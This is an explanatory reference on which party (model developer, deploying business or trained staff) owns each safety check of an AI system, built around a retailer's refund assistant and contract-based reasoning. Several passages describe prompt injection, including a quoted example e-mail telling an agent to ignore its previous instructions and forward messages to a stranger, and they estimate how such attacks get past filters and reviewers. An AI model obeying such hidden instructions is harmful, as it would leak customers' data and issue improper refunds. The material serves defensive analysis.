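# Who verifies which safety property of an AI system: developers, deployers and trained users

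## The parties, the four kinds of check and what it means to own a safety property

Most AI systems that people encounter at work or as customers come from more than one organisation. A laboratory trains a language model (a program that generates text and can send commands to other software) and sells access to it. A second organisation connects the model to its own data and tools and turns it into a product or a step in a workflow. Employees then learn to use the result. All three groups can check whether the system is safe, but they check different things, at different times and with different access, and there are some safety properties that nobody is responsible for checking.

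*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which no single actor has the complete picture: users know best what they want the system for, and so what happens if it fails, but they may not know about weaknesses that people earlier in the chain have already found. Deployers also lack information. According to *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), they are responsible for a system in use but typically see little of the development decisions its safety depends on.

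### A support assistant and the people around it

Consider an online retailer that buys access to a language model and builds a support assistant on it. The assistant reads customers' e-mails, looks up their orders in a database, writes replies and issues refunds. Small refunds go out automatically. Proposed refunds above a set amount appear on a screen, where a member of staff approves or rejects them.

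The laboratory that trained and released the model is the developer. The retailer is the deployer because it builds the model into a product and sets its instructions, data and tools. The staff who approve refunds are trained users, who have had some instruction in what the system does and where it fails. Legal definitions of these roles vary. The customers have none of these roles. They receive no training and cannot see the system they are writing to. They include the people a mistake would hurt and, occasionally, someone trying to trick the assistant.

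Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent, a model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to carry them out, into four components: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment whose files and systems it can reach. In the retailer's case, the developer supplies the model and the retailer chooses nearly everything else. Anthropic warns that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model open to attack. The retailer's choices do affect safety, since a model with no refund tool cannot issue a wrong refund, but Anthropic sells models and so has an interest in pointing to its customers' share of the work.

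### What each check can and cannot catch

In laboratory evaluation, the developer, or an outside evaluator it invites, tests the model before release for dangerous capabilities, willingness to help with harmful requests and similar risks. Only the developer can do some of this work, so the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives developers the testing that needs direct access to the model or its training data. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also points out that stopping a model from generating prohibited content at the source is more reliable than asking every company downstream to build overlapping safeguards.

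In the laboratory, the developer cannot observe the retailer's refund policy, its database or the wording of its instructions. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They concluded that testers can hardly construct a valid model-level evaluation without details of the deployment, such as which tools an agent has and how freely it acts.

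Simulation narrows the gap somewhat. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. The model talks to a customer, consults a database and issues refunds or changes bookings. They ran every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the provider allowed it. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, a task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if the model always completes it or always fails it, and 0.04 if the model succeeds three times in five. Average scores were low for all the models, so the same refund request could succeed on one run and fail on the next. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, although the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones.

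A simulated airline service desk differs from the retailer's own. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones.

Integration testing happens once the deployer has assembled the system, and should be repeated whenever a part changes. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency does it. The agency sends adversarial prompts to the whole application through one interface and judges only the responses, because instructions, retrieved documents and filters can all change how safe an application is. Its pilot on two public-facing chatbots used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying attack templates to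 the basic set.

Some failures exist only at this level. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that replies to a message about self-harm with empathy and says nothing unsafe. A general-purpose safety filter would pass the reply, but the company may not want the chatbot to attempt an answer at all.

The deployer's testers cannot look inside the model, and they can send only the prompts they think of. The Singapore pilot scored written replies, not actions such as refunds, and its designers list multi-turn conversations as future work. They also warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and they intend such tests to complement the developer's own. Testing from outside shows that something failed, but not where. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) criticizes evaluators for looking at models or deployed applications and missing the components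 between them.

Runtime monitoring begins when real customers write in. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counts any measurement of a system in at least partial operation as monitoring. The retailer can now see the actual mix of requests, a slow drift in refund decisions or a new trick spreading among customers, none of which a laboratory can reproduce. But it sees problems only after they have begun, and only in what it logs. It often has no correct answer to compare a decision against, so it can't tell a wrong refund from a right one until somebody investigates. Many products also give deployers few monitoring tools. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of their 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user hit the rate limit.

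User training is an indirect kind of check, since it prepares people to check each action they approve or reject. A trained employee may know things that no test includes, such as that a customer called yesterday about the same parcel. But the employee sees only one case at a time, so they cannot tell that the assistant gets one refund in thirty wrong, and they never see the refunds that go out automatically. Anthropic also reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts, and it added a mode to its programming tool in which the user approves a whole plan at once.

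How much the retailer relies on that employee depends on how much the assistant does unattended. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. The retailer uses both arrangements, one on each side of its refund threshold.

### Eight safety properties

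A safety property is a statement about a system's behaviour that must be true for the system to avoid harm and is precise enough to check. "The assistant is trustworthy" is too vague to qualify. The eight properties below would be adequate for the retailer, though their numbers are illustrative.

| Property | A version that somebody could check |
|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous requests | A customer who asks how to make a toxic gas from the shop's cleaning products gets no instructions. |
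| Resistance to prompt injection | No text inside an e-mail or attachment can cause a refund, database query or forwarded message that the retailer's instructions forbid. |
| Factual accuracy in the domain | In a monthly sample, at least 99 of 100 replies about returns and warranties match the current written policy. |
| Limits on what the system may do | The assistant cannot refund more than the customer paid, open another customer's record, or exceed the threshold without approval. |
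| Stable behaviour after a model update | On a fixed set of past cases the new version makes the same decisions as the old one, or a person has reviewed each difference. |
| Acceptable behaviour over long conversations | Rules that hold in the first reply still hold in the fiftieth. |
| Staff able to notice errors | Staff reject at least nine in ten of the wrong refunds that a supervisor slips into their queue. |
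| Ability to stop or roll back | A named employee can halt all refunds within five minutes and restore the previous configuration the same day. |

The wording of a safety property determines what a test of it can find. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the final state of the database is right and the customer has received the necessary information. An assistant can meet that standard and still break policy, for example by processing a return that the customer never confirmed. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated settings, therefore scores the procedure separately from the outcome.

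Resistance to prompt injection is probably the safety property that a single organisation is least able to own alone. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Anthropic's example is an e-mail telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The retailer's assistant reads strangers' e-mails all day, so an attacker can reach it without breaking in. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors traffic and has outside testers attack its systems, but it calls the combination "not a guarantee" and asks customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give the agent.

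### Owning a property

A party owns a safety property when it is assigned, able and empowered. It is assigned if the check is its job, able if it has the access, information and skill to make the check, and empowered if it can act on the result by repairing, restricting or withdrawing the system. If no single party meets all three conditions, the property is unowned, even if several parties each meet two.

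The test is this reference's working definition, not a term from law or any standard, but similar ideas to each part appear elsewhere. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls for exactly one accountable party for each component of a system. The *Standards Profile* assigns tasks according to who has the access and capability to do them. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on asked who can act on the problems that monitoring finds.

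Ownership can fail on any of the three counts. The staff in the approval queue have the assignment and can reject any refund, but if their screen shows only a name and an amount, they can't tell a wrong refund from a right one. After a model update, the retailer has the job of checking that refunds still come out right, and it has kept old cases to rerun. But if the developer has retired the previous version and the new one turns out to be worse, the retailer's only remedy is to switch the assistant off. That counts as power only if the business can run without the assistant. Even a way to stop the system may be missing. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents, and none for four agents that act autonomously.

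CoSAI works through an example in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data. It holds the model provider responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, the cloud platform for containing the damage, the application developer for input checks and access controls, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for responding to the incident. This division is sensible and better than the finger-pointing CoSAI wants to end, but it covers components, and the retailer needs the whole system to ensure that no e-mail can trigger an improper refund. All four parties could do their share without anyone testing the whole system for that property. There is a separate formal account of why sound parts can make an unsafe whole. The retailer is the natural owner of the joint property because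 it chose the parts and is the one that can test them together.

Several parties may be able to prevent a failure without any of them owning the check that would catch it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, describes a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. OpenAI observes that several parties could have prevented this.

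Legal liability is a separate matter, which CoSAI leaves to regulation and contracts. When Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay the customer $812.02. That award doesn't establish whether anyone at the airline had both the job of comparing the chatbot's answers with the policy and the means to do it. Moral blame is also separate from ownership, since a party can own a property, test it competently and deserve no blame for a failure that nobody could have foreseen. Responsibility without ownership is more worrying. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users who lack practical control, which amounts to assigning a check to people who are neither able nor empowered to do it.

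### When roles merge or multiply

One organisation can hold several roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the software around it and runs the service, so it can coordinate safety measures from training through to use. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of 30 agents had system cards (the documents in which developers report tests, risks and safeguards) written for the agent itself and not just for the underlying model. The four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. When one company holds several roles, the handoff, the point at which a system and the evidence about it pass from one party to the next, happens inside the company, where outsiders cannot watch it.

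Most products have more layers. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business assemble an agent from templates and automatically selects the OpenAI models it runs on. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product, in which the platform cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model. If the retailer had built its assistant this way, there would be two deployers in sequence, and "the deployer tests the integration" would no longer specify which one.

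A cloud company may also stand between developer and deployer, renting out models from several laboratories, as Amazon does with Bedrock. CoSAI's division of duties depends on what the customer buys. The vendor of a finished application is responsible for the standing instructions that steer the model, but a customer who builds on a rented platform takes on that responsibility, shares responsibility for the documents the system retrieves, and has to evaluate the model before choosing it. The reseller also adds a step before news of a weakness gets from the laboratory to the retailer.

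With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. The developer then has no traffic to monitor and cannot recall the model; a participant in one of the workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." If the retailer downloads one and trains it further on its own e-mails, the retailer partly becomes a developer, and the original test results may no longer apply. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a notice stating that documented safety properties hold only for the specific release and that anyone who modifies the model must evaluate it again. The notice is honest, but it leaves the evaluation to a retailer that has no laboratory to do it.

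### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single kind of evidence can settle who owns a property. Laws and frameworks show who is assigned responsibility for it, but very little about whether anyone carries out that responsibility. Developers' release documents show what they report having tested. If a result is missing, the developer may not have run the test or may not have published it. Military testing provides an example of independent testers trying a system with typical users before it enters service, though few retailers have a comparable testing setup.

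Whether a party is able to make its check is more a matter for theory and experiment. Theory can show that a gap is possible, but not how often it occurs. Experimenters can change one thing, such as the instructions around a model, and measure the effect on its safety, but in settings simpler than a working business. Studies of users measure how many planted errors people catch, usually with participants who know they are being watched. Field data come from real use, where several things change at once and causes are hard to separate. Accident reports can identify the check that was missing, but they cannot yield a failure rate because they cover only accidents that come to light. One of the workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

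## Why components that pass their tests can form an unsafe system

A support assistant may pay refunds to fraudsters even though the model passed its laboratory evaluation, the retailer's software passed its own tests, and the staff passed their training course. This can happen even when everyone tests honestly and well, because every tester assumes something about the rest of the system, and sometimes the assumption is false. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and software out of other companies' parts have dealt with this problem for decades and have a notation for it.

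### Contracts with conditions attached

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract (*A*, *G*). The assumption *A* is a condition on everything outside the component, and the guarantee *G* is what the component must do if *A* holds. If *A* is false, the component can do anything without breaking its contract.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives an example that could apply to the retailer. The contract's assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and its guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service reports a limit of $5,000 when the real one is $50, the agent can refund $4,000 without breaking its contract.

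To conclude that the whole system has some safety property *S*, the retailer needs two things to be true:

1. Every component's assumption follows from the guarantees of other components, or from facts about the environment.
2. The guarantees and those facts together imply *S*.

Designers can easily neglect the first condition because they often don't write their assumptions down. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, point out that nobody can check a system's actual properties against a hidden assumption. They say incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use are a recurring cause of rework between manufacturers and suppliers. They also cite industry figures from 2008 in which 63% of integration, testing and verification tasks in car projects ran late, and about 67% in medical projects. These figures measure delays rather than accidents and don't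 separate hidden assumptions from other causes, but they suggest that much of the trouble surfaces when the parts are put together.

Set notation makes this division of labour exact. The component *M*, its surroundings *E*, the assumption *A* and the guarantee *G* are each represented by the set of behaviours they permit. The component satisfies its contract if *A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*, and the surroundings satisfy their side if *E* ⊆ *A*. Together these conditions imply that *E* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*, so the guarantee holds in the assembled system. Westman and Nyberg (2017), in *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems*, apply this to a client who outsources a component. The supplier has to establish the condition on the component and the client the condition on the surroundings, and the contract is nearly all they need to share. Westman and Nyberg add a further condition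 on each side, because the guarantee also holds trivially when *E* ∩ *M* is empty, meaning that the component and its surroundings permit no behaviour in common.

Assumptions accumulate as a supplier makes more promises. *Pacti* (2023) defines an operation that combines two contracts, with assumptions *A* and *A*′ and guarantees *G* and *G*′, into (*A* ∩ *A*′, (*G* ∩ *G*′) ∪ ¬*A* ∪ ¬*A*′). The combined contract requires both guarantees where both assumptions hold, and requires nothing where either fails. So a developer who has shown that a model resists prompt injection under one set of conditions, and answers accurately under another, can promise both only to customers who meet both sets of conditions.

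### An assumption that nobody secures

All the numbers in this example are invented. The retailer receives 2,000 malicious e-mails a month, each with hidden instructions for the assistant. The developer measured that the model acts on 1% of such e-mails, which gives 20 harmful actions a month. The developer accepts this rate because it assumes that a competent person reviews each action before it takes effect.

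If the retailer's reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions, 2 get through, and if they catch only 5%, 19 do. The retailer has reviewers in both cases, so the answer to the checklist question "Is there human review?" would be yes either way. Two more rows in the table below change other things the developer assumed.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Harmful actions by the model | Reviewers stop | Get through |
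|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see every action and catch 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Reviewers see every action and catch 5% | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Reviewers catch 90%, but half the actions are small refunds that skip the queue | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Reviewers see every action and catch 90%, but attackers send 10,000 e-mails | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The model's test result is 1% in every row. If the retailer can tolerate at most five harmful actions a month, then with 2,000 malicious e-mails it needs reviewers who catch at least 75% of what the model lets through. Someone has to measure how much the reviewers actually catch. The developer can't, because it has no contact with them, and the retailer may not realize that the developer's 1% is safe enough only if they catch enough. Studies of users find that how often people catch errors varies widely by task.

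### Two parties that each rely on the other

Reliance can also be circular. A developer might promise to keep the model's errors rare if the retailer's staff review carefully and report the attacks they find. The retailer might promise careful review if errors are rare enough for its staff to look into each one. If *x* stands for "errors are rare" and *y* for "staff review carefully", the developer's contract amounts to "if *y*, then *x*" and the retailer's to "if *x*, then *y*".

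Each party can cite the other's guarantee as grounds for its own assumption. But both contracts still hold when *x* and *y* are both false. In that case, the staff are overloaded and report nothing, and the developer fixes nothing.

Circular reliance is sound for properties of the form "nothing bad ever happens" if both parties start in a good state and each keeps its guarantee for one step longer than the other has so far kept its own. A first failure is then impossible. For the retailer, this would mean measuring the error rate and the quality of review before launch and continuing to measure them afterwards, which is more work than exchanging assurances.

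ContrAgent, a system built by Xiao and colleagues, can help to show which side has failed. It compares each action an agent proposes with a library of contracts and reports a failed assumption separately from a violated guarantee. Whoever runs the policy service is then responsible for a bad authorisation record, and whoever built the agent is responsible for an excessive refund. The check uses no language model, so the same record always gives the same verdict. On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues found ContrAgent competitive with model-based checkers and much faster. However, its contracts cover only what it can observe at the agent's interface, so a refund within the limit would probably violate no contract even if it went to a fraudster with a plausible story.

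### Safeguards that fail on the same input

Adding another safeguard is a natural response to the 19 harmful actions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the retailer installs a filter that would miss 5% of the 2,000 malicious e-mails. The model would act on 1% of them, and the reviewers, tested alone, would miss 10%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or 0.1 harmful actions a month, so the retailer might expect one bad refund every ten months.

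The multiplication is valid only if the three failures are independent, and with an attacker involved they probably aren't. On its own, the filter would miss 100 e-mails, the model would act on 20 and the reviewers would miss 200. If the 20 that the model acts on are polite, well-written messages that look like ordinary returns, the filter and the reviewers may miss all 20 too. Then 20 harmful actions get through each month, 200 times the estimate. The three test results are compatible with any number from 0 to 20.

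The correct formula is the chain rule of probability:

P(all three miss) = P(filter misses) × P(model acts | filter missed) × P(reviewers miss | filter missed and model acted)

The last factor is the rate at which reviewers miss e-mails that have already passed two safeguards. Testing the reviewers on ordinary mistakes does not measure this rate, so the retailer has to run attacks through the whole system.

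*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule for a different arrangement, in which the system is safe only if every layer holds. If each of three layers holds 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97% of the time, however the failures are related. When failures overlap, the system fails on fewer occasions, and if the layers always fail together, it is safe 99% of the time. With backups, where a single success is enough, overlap makes the system less safe. The effect of correlated failures between two safeguards therefore depends on whether both must work or only one.

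The paper is a position paper with illustrative estimates and no measurements from a running system, but some of its warnings apply directly to the retailer. When several layers use the same language model, a single weakness may disable all of them. Using different models helps only partly, because the leading ones share much of their training data and all the layers examine the same plan. When a developer replaces the model, the contracts keep their structure, but somebody has to re-estimate every probability.

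### How car makers hand over assumptions

Car makers buy much of their electronics from suppliers, who often design a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier of a braking controller, for example, lists the safety requirements it expects the part to face and the conditions it expects in the rest of the car. It develops and tests the part against that list, then gives both to the car maker, who checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one doesn't match, somebody has to change the vehicle or the part, or show that the difference does no harm.

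When a customer and a supplier share the work on a particular vehicle, the standard requires them to make a development interface agreement. The agreement names a safety manager on each side, divides the safety activities between the two companies and lists the information and documents each must give the other. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the list of assumptions is *A*, and the agreement sets out who must ensure that *A* holds.

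Westman and Nyberg note that the standard also requires engineers to describe hazards by what anyone can observe "at the vehicle level", which prevents suppliers from defining hazards in terms of their own part. A proper safety contract for a component therefore has to mention things outside the component. For the retailer, the equivalent hazards are money leaving the account or a stranger reading someone's order history.

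A general-purpose language model is an element out of context, and its developer could publish a list of assumptions of use with it. But the analogy is limited, because a braking controller has a narrow function and its supplier can make a fair guess at the surroundings, while a language model may end up in a shop, a hospital or a programmer's terminal. ISO 26262 also deals with hazards that arise when equipment malfunctions. A model that obeys an instruction hidden in an e-mail has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, since its developer trained it to follow instructions. Car engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but are still not good enough for the situation.

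In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast traditional safety engineering, or "downstream" safety, which assesses a system in its context of use, with "upstream" safety work on frontier models. Upstream work typically considers matters beyond any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A supplier who does only upstream work has no list of assumptions about roads and weather to hand over, because it never tested for a particular road.

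### Leveson's view: accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interactions among a system's parts and nobody can find it by examining the parts one at a time. An engineer can establish that a valve is reliable by testing it, but whether the plant is safe depends on what the rest of the plant does when the valve opens.

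One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. According to the most likely explanation, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. On her reading, the legs and the software both met their requirements, so more testing of either against those requirements would not have found the problem.

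Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and an adequate mental or formal model of how it behaves. Many accidents happen because that model no longer matches the process. The retailer's reviewers have a goal and a reject button. They observe the assistant through one screen, and their mental model of how it goes wrong comes from a training course. If the developer updates the AI model the month after the course, the reviewers' mental model may be out of date even though the approval queue looks the same. Leveson applies the same analysis higher up, to managers and regulators, who also have out-of-date models of what they control.

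Contract theorists and Leveson agree that components that work correctly on their own can form an unsafe system, but they disagree about how much working on each component separately can prevent this. Contracts allow separate development if the list of assumptions is complete. Leveson doubts that designers of a complex system can complete that list by analysing its parts separately. The lander case supports her view, since the missing assumption looks obvious only in hindsight. Her own method has a similar weakness, because analysts who study the whole system can still overlook a dangerous interaction, and the method doesn't estimate the probability that they have.

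### Whether any safety property belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an e-mail that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The harm is in the page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing e-mails is to make it refuse to write any e-mails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in e-mail scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

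The argument is about missing information, so it also applies to more capable models. The retailer's assistant has the same difficulty when a customer says that a parcel never arrived, because it can't learn from safety training whether the customer has the parcel.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their title suggests. Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They do not call testing or training models useless. They also list exceptions where the output is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether there was consent.

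*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is partly over different questions, since Narayanan and Kapoor discuss where somebody has enough information to judge safety, while the reply addresses where it is useful to intervene. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse all nude images precisely because the model can't judge consent, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as a worthwhile tradeoff.

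Dangerous knowledge in freely downloadable weights is a harder case for them. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and watch for suspicious accounts. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can train it further to undo its refusals. Every safeguard that the essay would put outside the model is then either absent or applies only when somebody tries to buy a pathogen. If the weights contain usable instructions for a weapon, only the developer could have checked for them before release.

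The AI Snake Oil essay responds that information on pathogens is already on the internet, that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result, and that most questions along the way are ordinary biology. It argues that evaluators should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do. This is a good standard, and it makes context relevant again, because how much harm a piece of knowledge can do depends on the world outside the model. But it doesn't settle who has to check whether the model contains that knowledge. The answer lies in the weights, and the developer is the party that can examine and change them before release. The premise that models add little to a web search also dates from early 2024, so evaluators have to test it again for each stronger model.

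Contracts can express how far a property belongs to the model. The less the property assumes about the model's surroundings, the more it belongs to the model. "The weights contain no usable synthesis route" needs almost no such assumptions, although it must still hold after further training. "No refund exceeds what the customer paid" depends almost entirely on assumptions about the order database, the refund tool and the retailer's rules. Resistance to prompt injection falls between the two.

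Narayanan and Kapoor also think a developer would rather not find out that its model is useful for a crime it has no way to prevent, because the finding would only embarrass it. If it finds the model giving dangerous answers, by contrast, it can retrain the model and avoid bad press. They recommend that third parties lead the testing for misuse that developers can't prevent.

### How far each party can see

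Someone who can see both one party's assumptions and another's guarantees has to check that they match. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that in AI there is often no such person. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which ones those companies deal with, but often none beyond that. For example, exam-monitoring software that a university buys from one company may use Amazon's face recognition.

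They identify four features of these chains. Production, deployment and use are split among parties that depend on one another. The parties and the data flows between them keep changing, so a chain may differ from one run to the next. Large providers operate across many markets and at several stages of production. The chains are consolidating around a few of those providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

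A fault can spread far through such a chain. If a face-recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, all applications built on it inherit the bias, and the applications' makers may notice only when something odd happens. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that statistical guarantees may no longer hold when companies combine systems, partly because each company may have tested its component against a different kind of attack. They conclude that in many cases no party knows or controls enough of both production and deployment to assess the risks reliably.

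Car makers and their suppliers can negotiate an interface agreement, but a small customer of an AI service usually gets a standard contract that lets the provider change or withdraw the service. The provider depends very little on any one customer, so the retailer has little leverage to ask which assumptions the 1% figure is based on.

Cobbe and colleagues reason from law, technology and economics, not from a survey of actual supply chains. Such surveys are still scarce, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the empirical documentation of these relationships relatively underdeveloped. But later work has reached similar conclusions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that companies probably keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial confidentiality, and that some risks come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only when those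 technologies are in use. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes gaps between organisations in a framework of nine conditions under which, it argues, nobody can achieve accountability for AI.

### What developers think is their job

A party may see a problem and still not regard it as its responsibility. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on semi-structured interviews with 27 people who build AI systems, recruited partly through existing contacts and referrals. The participants included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to large multinationals, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. They lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and all but one identified as men.

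Most participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they tended to place the responsibility elsewhere in the chain. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer makes gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing components did not take full responsibility for the framework beneath it. He also did not consider bias in the output his job, because he thought the next engineer would know about bias and the client had final responsibility. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company, who worked closer to the users, was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers.

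Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that a programmer can use without knowing what is inside them. Modularity makes large systems possible, but it also hides the assumptions that an integrator would need to check. A student in the study was building software to detect cancer in X-ray images and did not know how the X-ray machine worked, which made it hard for him to recognise the limits of his data. On some teams, contractors filled in the ethics paperwork, including the model card, a short document meant to inform the next party of a model's uses and limits.

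Interviews with 27 people, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common these attitudes are. They also took place before companies began to sell agents built on language models. But they offer a reason why two competent parties might each leave a check to the other without ill will. There were exceptions. One team removed parts of its toolkit that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition, though it knew that a determined customer could rebuild them.

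Widder and Nafus suggest three approaches. Companies could keep the modular division and let each party add what it knows to a document that is passed along with the model. They could strengthen the connections between suppliers and customers, with customers asking harder questions and contracts requiring suppliers to answer. Or developers could give up general-purpose modules and build for one setting together with the people in it. This last approach can be slow. Widder and Nafus cite a patient intake form that took 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers.

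### Making the chain itself the thing to evaluate

Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh propose in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators study the "cascade", which is how components along the chain change one another's inputs and outputs. Some components add information, such as retrieved documents. Others change the model's behaviour, add a user's history, remove material or alter the presentation. Because different organisations control different components, the cascade is also a sequence of decisions by people who may never have spoken to each other.

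Their example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, the company's server passes on an intervention plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The employee was having a stressful afternoon, but now has a formal report on file. It is hard to say which component failed. The classifier was arguably right, given what the database had sent it.

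Neumann and Singh find that researchers who audit components usually vary one and leave the others unchanged, so they miss effects that appear only in combination. Openly published weights let an auditor inspect the model, but the software around it may remain closed. Agents are even harder to audit because they may choose their tools during the task, making the chain of components slightly different each time.

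The proposal is conceptual, with no measurements of how often cascades cause harm and no finished test procedure. Testing every combination of settings would take a lot of work, since five components with four settings each already make 1,024 combinations. Contracts could reduce the number, because a tester who knows each component's assumptions can start with the combinations in which one component's setting breaks another's assumption. Neumann and Singh also recommend tracing data through the points where components meet. For the retailer, that would mean recording what the filter passed, what the model read, what it proposed and what the reviewer saw. The retailer can record most of this itself, but for anything inside the developer's service it depends on what the developer agrees to disclose.

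## What laws and industry frameworks assign to each party

A retailer can ask which conditions a developer's test results depend on, but the developer may not have to answer. Industry frameworks, statutes and supervisors' guidance now assign many of the checks on an AI system to a particular party, and a few require one party to inform another. Most of the binding duties fall on developers of the largest models and makers of systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, and few apply to an assistant that issues refunds.

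### One accountable party per component

Version 1.0 of CoSAI's voluntary framework, published in May 2026, divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model. It also defines eight roles. Five of them supply the model, the data, the computing platform, the service that runs the model, and the software for building agents. An application developer turns these into a product, and users work with it. The eighth role, governance, sets the rules and checks that people follow them. Under the framework, each component should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do part of the work.

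The framework's tables of duties have only five columns, and one of them, "End User/Organization", covers both the retailer and its staff. For user training, the parties in that column are accountable, the application developer is responsible for carrying it out, and everyone else supports. If the staff in the approval queue fail to catch wrong refunds, nobody can tell from the table whether the retailer trained them badly or they ignored good training.

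In CoSAI's chatbot case, a prompt injection exposes personal data. If the model provider, the cloud platform, the application developer and the deploying organisation can all show that they did their part, who is accountable for the leak?

The deploying organisation is best placed to own, by default, whatever the division into components leaves unassigned. In CoSAI's scheme, requirements pass down from the business layer, which the customer owns, or shares with the vendor if it buys a finished application. The deploying organisation also normally holds the governance role, which includes evaluating how well security measures work throughout the system's life, and it can switch the system off.

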